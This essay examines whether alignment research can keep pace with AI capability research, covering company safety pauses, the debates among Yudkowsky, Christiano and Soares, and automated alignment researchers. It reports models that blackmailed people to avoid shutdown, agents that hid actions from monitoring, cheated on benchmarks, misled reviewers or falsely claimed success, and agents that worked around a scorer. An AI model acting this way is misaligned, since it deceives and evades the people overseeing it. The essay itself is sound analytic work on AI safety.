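Companies also choose how careful to be, partly in response to their rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to confirm the risk first and announce any change. Anthropic went further in February 2026, rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause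 without a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic still paused some of its training six months after dropping the pledge. But the change shows why recorded delays may understate the time alignment needs. Companies at nearly the same level of capability will tend to choose short delays whether or not the alignment work is finished.

A short delay may mean that the safety work was easy or that it was incomplete. OpenAI's 11-day pause uncovered serious flaws, which suggests that the company looked hard. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research described other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers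 had not verified the repairs.

Long delays are also hard to interpret. In August, many of OpenAI's jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Part of that delay is one-off, because OpenAI had built the earlier systems with weaker protection, and the next model may not need the same work.

Developers could produce better evidence by setting a safety standard before training starts, then recording when a model reaches its capability target and when it meets the standard. The time between the two dates would be a reasonable estimate of the delay if outside evaluators decided whether the model had passed. Developers would also have to record safety work done before the capability target, or a company that started early would appear to have spent no time on it.

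## Why alignment research may advance more slowly than capability research

OpenAI could repair the flaws it found during its 11-day pause because engineers already knew how to fix software of that kind. If nobody knows how to solve a safety problem, a company that pauses has to wait for a discovery it can't schedule. The timing claim therefore also depends on how fast alignment research advances compared with capability research. People who expect alignment research to lag behind give five main reasons: it gets poorer feedback, its most important test may allow only one attempt, more of its steps have to be done in order, its results may stop working as systems improve, and fewer people work on it.

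### Poorer feedback

Researchers can test whether a change in training made a model better at mathematics by giving it a set of problems and counting the right answers. Counting good and bad actions is a less reliable test of whether a model has good goals. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be checked gets the same score as one that would behave well anyway.

In "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky traces this difference to what training corrects. Training penalises the wrong predictions that a system makes when it has a false belief. But a system with the wrong goal can understand the world perfectly well, and as long as it does what its trainers want during training, nothing pushes its goal towards the right one.

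Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects the feedback to get worse as models improve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that people can fix a fault if they can read the record of what a model did and recognise what was wrong. They lose this "ground truth" once a model's actions are too complicated to understand. Hubinger thought models at the time were still well short of that point. People needed another model's help to read some of the longest records, but they could understand the actions. Length alone can be a serious obstacle, though, as METR's investigators found when they had to rely on unreliable AI readers after the attack on Hugging Face.

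Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure will not force them to solve it. But he thinks researchers can still learn a great deal from experiments. They can build small models that show alignment failures and set interpretability standards that today's tools do not meet. He also expects people to be able to check much work they could not have produced themselves, because checking is far easier than producing in almost every field. In his view, the lack of commercial pressure makes alignment vastly harder as an institutional problem but not much harder as a scientific one.

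Some results since then support him. Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, describes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) how the company measures misbehaviour with automated audits. One AI agent receives a scenario, such as one involving a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. Another model then judges the record of their interaction. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time.

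The remedies were fairly simple. Earlier models often blackmailed people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added example answers, reinforcement learning tasks and synthetic data for the reward model, and Leike reports that this kind of misbehaviour has been close to zero since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise when it was being tested. The model then recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less, which suggests that its good scores had not come mainly from recognising tests.

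An audit can still make a model look better than it is, because developers correct the faults it finds. Suppose a model has 100 faults and the audit can detect 80 of them. If the developers correct 76 of those, the number of detectable faults falls by 95%, from 80 to 4, but the total falls by only 76%, from 100 to 24, and the audit cannot detect 20 of the faults that remain. Different tests may also give conflicting results. Leike rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 level with Opus 4.5, yet METR later detected a record rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol.

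Researchers have also found ways to measure progress on overseeing more capable models. In weak-to-strong experiments, a weaker model supplies the training labels for a stronger one, in the way that people might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (score with weak labels − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

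Suppose a weak model scores 60, and a strong model scores 80 when trained on correct labels but 75 when trained on the weak model's labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. Researchers can use PGR to compare methods as easily as they compare mathematics scores. But they need correct labels to calculate it, so they have to hope that the best method will also work on tasks where nobody has correct labels.

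Leike accepts that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. He also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, although Anthropic's oversight research concentrated on them for much of 2025. Still, better models improve some of the feedback. Mahmoud and colleagues compared weak and strong checkers and showed that better models make stronger judges. Larger reward models also withstand more optimisation. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, concludes that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

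### A test that nobody can repeat

If a new training method produces a weak model, the developer loses some money and tries again. Yudkowsky argues in "AGI Ruin" that alignment researchers can't try again after a serious mistake with a system powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from it. Researchers can study weaker systems first, but their methods have to work on the "first critical try" with a dangerous one.

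He would count a powerful system as a success if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem can be solved, and guesses that researchers could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, or in a century without the textbook if they had unlimited attempts. He is pessimistic because they have neither the textbook nor unlimited attempts, and because their time is limited. Two years after one developer can build a system able to destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to as well.

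Christiano agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that researchers can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. He also expects plenty of warning, because training rewards systems for doing impressive things. A system that hid its abilities would lose out to one that used them, so people should see AIs do slightly less extraordinary things before any AI can do something extraordinary.

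The two also disagree about problems that appear late. Yudkowsky points out that only fairly capable systems will have the problem of deceiving their developers. If deception is about the midpoint in the sequence of problems, half of them will first arise in systems that may be hiding what they do. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference, and if they succeed, they can study the later problems too. This is a good answer if the later problems arrive slowly enough to study, but deception and the ability to take over could arrive together.

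Researchers' chance of success can depend heavily on whether they can rehearse on weaker systems. Suppose they have to solve ten independent problems and, without rehearsal, have a 90% chance of solving each. Their chance of solving all ten is 35%. If rehearsals catch half of the mistakes, the chance for each problem rises to 95%, and the chance of solving all ten rises to 60%. But if five of the problems never appear in weaker systems, the overall chance is only 46%.

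Hubinger wants researchers to deliberately create problems that would otherwise appear later. They can train a "model organism", a model with a known fault, and test whether their methods detect and remove it. Because they planted the fault, they know what the tests should find, which they might not know with a more capable model. Anthropic's researchers learned about inoculation prompting partly in this way. Hubinger expects such tests to provide the best evidence that a future training method is safe, since people may not be able to judge the finished model directly. This approach depends on researchers correctly guessing which faults to build, and a fault that arises naturally may be harder to remove than a planted one.

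### Steps that wait for one another

Soares argued in 2022 that alignment research needs more serial time than capability research. Ten people can run ten experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on a new concept has to wait until somebody thinks of it. On this view, hiring many more researchers later cannot fully make up for years lost now.

A formula shows why this could matter. If a field needs S years of serial work and P years of work that people can divide up, and it multiplies its staff by n, it finishes in

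S + P ÷ n years

Suppose alignment and capability research would each take ten years with their present staff. Suppose also that alignment needs six years of work that must be done in sequence and four years of work that can be divided among more people, while capability research needs two and eight. If both fields double their staff, alignment takes eight years and capability research takes six. With ten times the staff, they take 6.4 years and 2.8. Alignment therefore falls further behind as the two fields grow at the same rate.

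Nobody has measured these proportions, and capability research has serial steps too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double progress. A factory can double its output by building a second production line, but two teams that discover the same algorithm are no more useful than one team. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. If capability research in the example needed four years of serial work rather than two, ten times the staff would finish it in 4.6 years, and much of the gap would disappear.

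Yudkowsky uses an example from capability research to show how long a field can go without a simple solution that works. For decades, most neural networks used a function called the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is never more than a quarter. Training passes information about errors backwards through the layers and multiplies it by this slope at each one, so after ten layers the slopes alone have shrunk it to a millionth or less. A much simpler function, max(x, 0), has a slope of 1 for every positive input and avoids that shrinkage. Researchers took decades to find, test and widely adopt it. This is good evidence that some ideas take a long time, but because the example comes from capability research, it isn't evidence that alignment ideas take longer.

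How much a larger field helps also depends on how much the ideas vary in value. If their values are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 is only about twice as far above average as the best of ten. If the chance that an idea is worth more than x is 1/x, the best of 1,000 is typically about a hundred times as valuable as the best of ten, so trying many ideas at once would help much more. But if it takes three years to find out whether any of them works, adding researchers can't produce the answer sooner.

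Much current alignment research looks easy to divide among teams. Hubinger recommends nine lines of work, including looking inside networks, training models to report their intentions honestly, and preventing a misaligned model from sabotaging research, and most of these can be pursued at the same time. But some depend on others. For example, a team can't test a training method on a realistic model organism until someone has built one. Soares could also reply that the work people find easy to divide isn't what matters most.

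### Whether alignment survives a jump in ability

A field progresses more slowly if it has to keep replacing its results. Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) argues that this will happen to alignment. He expects that an AI will at some point become so good at general reasoning that it masters fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects its abilities to carry over to these new situations, but not the good behaviour its developers have taught it.

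His main example is human evolution, which Turner also uses. Even when people became clever enough to understand why hunger and sexual desire had evolved, they did not make having descendants their aim, and they invented condoms. Their intelligence still worked in a world quite unlike the one where it evolved, but the link between their desires and reproduction became much weaker.

Soares explains the difference by comparing good reasoning to a valley that systems roll into from many directions. A system can learn to form accurate beliefs and plan well from very different tasks, because those skills help with almost everything. The skills work equally well for almost any goal, so there is no similar valley around the goals people want. A capable system also has reasons to drop some of the behaviour it has learned. Suppose a company trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from a video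 game, and concludes that the AI accepts being switched off. Once the AI can plan seriously in the real world, it may realise that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its other goals.

Christiano doubts that developers will ever have to transfer alignment across such a jump. They can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, and he sees no sign of a method that would skip the intermediate stages. He also prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because breeders choose the traits they want. If people were bred to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would probably stay that way up to the highest level of ability now found in humans. If the cleverest of them supervised the breeding carefully, it might keep working far beyond that.

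*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. This could be true because recognising a cruel plan takes less ability than carrying one out, so a model could learn what people object to before it can do much harm. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI and how much it will act on its own. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. A model can also recognise cruelty without avoiding it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, spent days working out what the scorer would object to so that they could get around it.

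Hubinger breaks the general worry into three routes to misalignment. His estimates are the chances that each would be a catastrophic problem:

| Route | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5% to 10% | 1% to 5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10% to 15% | It has happened, but only in forms that people can easily detect |
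| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world produces an agent with its own goals | 20% to 25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested |

Hubinger lowered the first estimate because models trained only to predict text kept behaving like predictors as they grew. This supports the optimists, though he had already thought this route the least likely.

On the second route, he expects the easy cases to give way to harder ones. A language model can imitate many characters, including AIs from fiction and its prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave. Training rarely rewards a weak model for imitating the superintelligence, because it does so badly, but a stronger model does it better and earns more reward. If that character is misaligned, it may hide its misalignment much more skilfully than a fictional villain who openly resorts to blackmail. Methods that removed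 the villain might then do little to remove the superintelligent character.

The third route is the closest to Soares's argument. Companies want AI that can run a business for months, and a system that does this well will tend to acquire money and influence and to avoid being shut down. If enough training on such tasks gives it long-term goals of its own, it has a reason to behave well until training ends, because training might otherwise change those goals. Reward then stops correcting the goals, since the behaviour already looks right. In late 2025, Hubinger thought developers had done too little of this training to test the idea. OpenAI's long-running models of 2026 are a step towards such training, but their faults, which employees noticed during use, are not the hidden goals Hubinger describes.

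Soares admits that his prediction is hard to test, because he expects most warning signs to resemble ones people have already seen. He does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy, since a model can learn those answers like any others. A technical theory of intelligence could change his mind, and so might systems that pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He does not say which levels, so it is hard for anyone else to tell when his prediction has failed.

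### People, money and computing power

Soares considers alignment a scientific problem of roughly the kind that people have solved before, and says it is "flatly false" that he thinks it is extraordinarily difficult in purely technical terms. He is pessimistic because almost nobody works on the parts he thinks are hardest. In a follow-up essay, he reviews several research proposals to explain why he thinks the sharp left turn is neglected. If he is right, alignment is slow mainly because of how people choose to spend their effort, which they could change.

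Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people switch it off. Christiano thinks this is weak evidence that no such formula exists, because MIRI is small and could not solve most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. He concludes that people mostly do not know how hard alignment is. Alignment research may have made little progress simply because it has received little effort.

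How unequal the effort is depends on what counts as alignment research. Take an imaginary company with 1,000 technical staff, and suppose each definition in this table includes the work in the rows above it:

| What counts as alignment research | Alignment staff | Other staff for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Problems expected in systems more capable than people | 20 | 49 |
| Finding and correcting misbehaviour in current models | 100 | 9 |
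| Training models to follow instructions and satisfy users | 300 | 2.3 |

Soares would probably use something like the first definition. Someone who thinks alignment is part of making AI useful might use the third. Counting papers has the same difficulty, because a paper on teaching a model to follow instructions could be classed as alignment or capability research.

Alignment's share of spending on computing depends even more on the definition. Suppose a company uses 100 units to run its models, 20 to monitor them (the proportion in OpenAI's estimate) and one for alignment experiments. Alignment accounts for about 17% of the total if monitoring counts and less than 1% if it does not. Monitoring may prevent an attack, but developers don't learn from monitoring alone how to build a model that wouldn't attempt one.

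Even an agreed ratio of capability staff to alignment staff would not be enough to predict which field will finish first. If capability research has fifty times the staff but needs a hundred times the work, alignment could still be ahead. The ratio also doesn't account for what the fields share. Alignment researchers use models, computers and programming tools funded by capability work, and some of their methods help to sell products. Capability research still has an advantage because customers notice its results, which gives companies a reason to pay for it even when nobody is worried about safety.

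Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks more effort would make a large difference. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. His personal estimate combines extra research with extra time, so it does not show how far money alone would speed up the research.

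### How hard researchers think alignment is

Most AI researchers think alignment is harder than other problems in their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Asked how hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI, 36% chose "harder" and 21% chose "much harder". But respondents did not generally think alignment was more valuable to work on than other problems.

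These answers are consistent if researchers think the problem is too distant or too vague to work on yet. They also help explain unequal effort, since people tend not to choose a harder problem unless they expect a greater benefit from solving it. The survey is weaker evidence about how long alignment research will take, because a hard problem may take less time than an easy one if more people work on it, and because most AI experts are not experts in alignment. The answers also date from 2023, before most of the experiments that Leike and Hubinger discuss.

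The same series of surveys shows how quickly expectations about capability have changed. Katja Grace has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Each round asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which they gave this a 50% chance moved from 2061 in the first round to 2042 in the latest, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed. If alignment needs a fixed number of years, researchers now expect to have far less time for it.

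The answers depend heavily on the question. In the latest survey, the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

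Hubinger compares how hard alignment might be with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, using a scale by his colleague Chris Olah. P versus NP is an open question in mathematics about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If developers only have to remove faults they can easily detect, Hubinger thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. He thinks it could easily be as hard as Apollo, and that the success so far does not rule this out. The level of difficulty affects timing, since Apollo took less than a decade once a government had decided to pay for it, but nobody could have set a date for settling P versus NP.

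Leike and Hubinger both think current models are fairly well aligned, and say that the problem of aligning systems whose work people can't understand is still unsolved. Leike is more hopeful because simple remedies have kept working as developers used more reinforcement learning, and because he expects models' abilities to increase smoothly enough for the remedies to keep up. Hubinger gives those successes less weight because they all came in cases where people could check the results.

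Hubinger was still worried in September 2026, when the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade. Christiano was also worried, although his reply to Yudkowsky contains many of the best arguments for optimism. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. These statements don't measure how fast alignment research is moving, but Christiano had argued in 2022 that researchers could learn from experiments and still run out of time, because companies can build powerful systems without waiting for the results.

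## Whether AI systems can do the alignment research in time

If human researchers can't finish the alignment work before companies build dangerous systems, AI systems might do some of it. The plan is to use AI that is good at research but not yet very dangerous to work out how to align the next generation. That generation then helps to align the one after it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the main argument for automating alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He uses Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that such an AI should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and may be much easier. So if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the AI researcher first and finish the work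 much faster with its help. If they couldn't, the AI researcher might still succeed, though Carlsmith accepts that research at the best human level may not be enough. He most fears that AI will speed up capability research while alignment research still depends on a few slow human researchers.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years by building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then running it on a very large scale. To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

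OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. That was a fixed amount, so if the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the promise would cover only 2% of it.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the team. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept its promise about computing power. According to Fortune, the researchers Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns and the co-founder John Schulman had also left by August.

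The team ended more than three years before its deadline, so its history is weak evidence about whether the plan can work. It is better evidence that a company can withdraw its support long before anyone knows whether a plan works. The research continued elsewhere. Leike and Kirchner, both now at Anthropic, worked on Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents improved weak-to-strong training more than human researchers did.

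### Ten failures and an automated repair team

Another Anthropic project applied the idea to misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
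| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
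| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to repair a small open model with 2 billion to 7 billion weights. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent had to write the paper before seeing the score, so it could not invent an explanation afterwards. The work continued for up to 48 hours.

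The agents could not train the model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, and they could not use test questions. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read their code before each run to enforce these rules.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

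If a model scored 40 out of 100 before training and 85 after it, the method closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

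The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading method for each failure also improved the score on a benchmark the agents did not know about, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour, the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

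### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the project team then implemented and tested. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

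The project team warns that this is not a direct comparison, because the human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score. It adds that researchers at leading companies might have produced better ideas, given more time and resources. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so the optimiser's curse applies. If all 150 were equally good, random variation alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

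The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human result they are compared with. For deception, Anthropic's summary compares the agents' average of 85% with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. A fairer experiment would give people a score after every attempt, as the agents had, along with the same number of attempts and the same help with writing code.

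In a further test, 30 groups of agents that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. This suggests the agents did not need a person to choose their starting point, but they still depended on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research from one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although a single run is weak evidence.

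The plan also requires weaker systems to align stronger ones, but here a strong model repaired weak ones. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released closed 72%.

This is encouraging, but the two models were close in strength, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. The early version had also received some alignment training, and the 65% is the best of many attempts on the same audit. The 65% covers only the ten chosen failures, whereas Anthropic's own training has to deal with many others.

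### Known failures and unknown ones

The agents' success is good evidence that AI can repair a failure once people have described it and built several tests for it. The repairs also improved results on unseen tests, so they were more than tricks for raising particular scores. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so even for known failures the result depended on people supplying varied tests.

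The paper is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has found. An undiscovered failure has no score for an agent to improve, and repairing one failure can make another worse. The paper's change of title reflects this limit. An earlier version was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Researchers could test the question more directly by hiding one of the ten failures, letting the agents repair the other nine, and then measuring the tenth. If the score on the tenth improved too, that would be some reason to expect benefits for failures outside the list.

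Serious failures may also take longer to observe. OpenAI's employees discovered new kinds of misbehaviour in the company's long-running model only by using it. Five agents testing 150 methods between them need 30 rounds each, which fits into 48 hours if a round takes about an hour and a half. If each round required three days of watching a model at work, the search would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues expect these delays to make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

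One proposal is to train an AI to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, and another to predict whether a repair will work before anyone runs a long experiment. A third system would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. These tools would shorten the delay between noticing a failure and repairing it, but someone would still have to notice the failure or predict it correctly.

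### Why AI may speed up capability research more

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. In what he calls "number go up" work, they check whether a score has improved. In normal science, they check whether the explanations of experiments fit the data and predict new results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can judge results only by thinking and arguing. AI developers can train and correct an AI researcher most easily when its results are easy to judge. People have a much poorer record of reaching agreement in conceptual research than in physics or biology.

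Capability research has many scores to improve, and alignment research has some. Much of the remaining alignment work is normal science, but parts are conceptual, such as deciding whether the evidence shows that a new kind of system is safe. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, similarly expects experiments to be the easiest part to automate, and counts benchmark design as conceptual work. By that division, people did the hardest part of Chen and colleagues' project when they designed the benchmark, before the agents started.

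There are also reasons to expect the difference to be small. Capability researchers also have to deal with AI that cheats or flatters them, so companies will pay for better ways of judging its work. Alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments, which could let AI agents run more of them. If AI automates the experimental part of alignment research, it can use experiments to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. Carlsmith finds these points encouraging but not decisive, partly because developers may not get a second try after a mistaken safety assessment. Companies might also learn to judge difficult work only after they have built much more powerful AI.

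AI companies' own figures suggest that AI already does much of the work of building AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one such figure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes an amended filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warns investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Both statements come from Anthropic, which has reasons to disclose risks and to advertise its technology when selling shares. Public test results are consistent with these statements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later.

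Coding is only part of research, so AI can write 80% of the code without doing 80% of the research. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project still takes 55% as long as before. The Next Web reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps nobody can speed up eventually determine how long the whole job takes.

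### A model with two speeds

The same law shows how AI could speed up alignment research but speed up capability research more. As with hiring more staff, only part of the work gets faster. Suppose that without AI, alignment would take six years and capability four. AI makes the work ten times faster, except for 10% of alignment work and 2% of capability work, which stay as slow as before, perhaps because people have to judge the results. Alignment then takes 6 × (0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 10), or about 1.1 years, and capability takes 4 × (0.02 + 0.98 ÷ 10), or about 0.5 years. The gap shrinks from two years to about eight months, but alignment now takes 2.4 times as long as capability, up from 1.5 times.

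Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens during the gap. An eight-month pause in capability research would be easier to arrange than a two-year one. But if nobody pauses, capabilities advance as much in those eight months as they would have in about 5.7 years at the old speed, compared with two years in the original gap. A developer's lead also shrinks in calendar time. If rivals are one year behind at the old speed and everyone speeds up equally, the lead falls to about six weeks, which is less than a fifth of the gap instead of half.

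The figures are invented, and other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumption | Alignment | Capability | Alignment finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years later |
| Ten times faster, with 10% of alignment and 2% of capability unchanged | 1.14 years | 0.47 years | 8 months later |
| A hundred times faster, with the same shares unchanged | 0.65 years | 0.12 years | 6 months later |
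| Ten times faster, with 10% of both unchanged | 1.14 years | 0.76 years | 5 months later |
| Ten times faster, with 2% of alignment and 10% of capability unchanged | 0.71 years | 0.76 years | 3 weeks earlier |
| Ten times faster for alignment only | 1.14 years | 4 years | Almost 3 years earlier |

Making AI even faster hardly reduces the gap, because the part of alignment work that AI doesn't speed up takes more than seven months by itself. The order reverses in the fifth row, which might describe a world where capability research has to wait for very large training runs while alignment experiments stay small. In the last row, developers choose to use AI researchers for alignment but not for capability. Competing companies have little reason to make that choice on their own.

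### Whether people can trust the results

An AI that does alignment research may itself be misaligned, and could sabotage its work or withhold good ideas. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in their study, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, and it relied partly on their written reasoning, where they were not trying hard to hide anything.

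Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They consider a programme in which each generation of AI helps to estimate the chance that the next is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new system and it joins the programme. Some of the necessary judgements have no clear standard, and human experts regularly get them wrong. Training an AI to satisfy those experts removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. This is Goodhart's law with human approval as the proxy, so the claim that optimisation amplifies misalignment would apply to alignment research itself.

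Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI to make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for hidden goals a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Current systems already produce misleading work when a task is too hard. They cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

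Correct results can still add up to a wrong conclusion if researchers mistakenly treat them as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system has hidden goals, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if it has none. If the results are independent, the chance falls to about one in 59,000. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that together they provide no more evidence than one, it falls only to 25%. This mistake is more likely when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. The risk of error also accumulates over generations of systems. If each generation's safety assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, there is an 18% chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations.

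Having people check everything would use up much of the time saved. One person spending an hour on each of Chen and colleagues' 1,601 short papers would need about 40 working weeks.

### Ways to check the work

One approach is to train AI systems on research problems that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to problems they can't. Developers can test this on a smaller scale by training systems on easy physics problems and testing them on harder ones. But they can only predict whether the skill will carry over to problems without known answers. Bowkis and colleagues think that researchers need a much better theory of how training generalises before they can rely on this approach.

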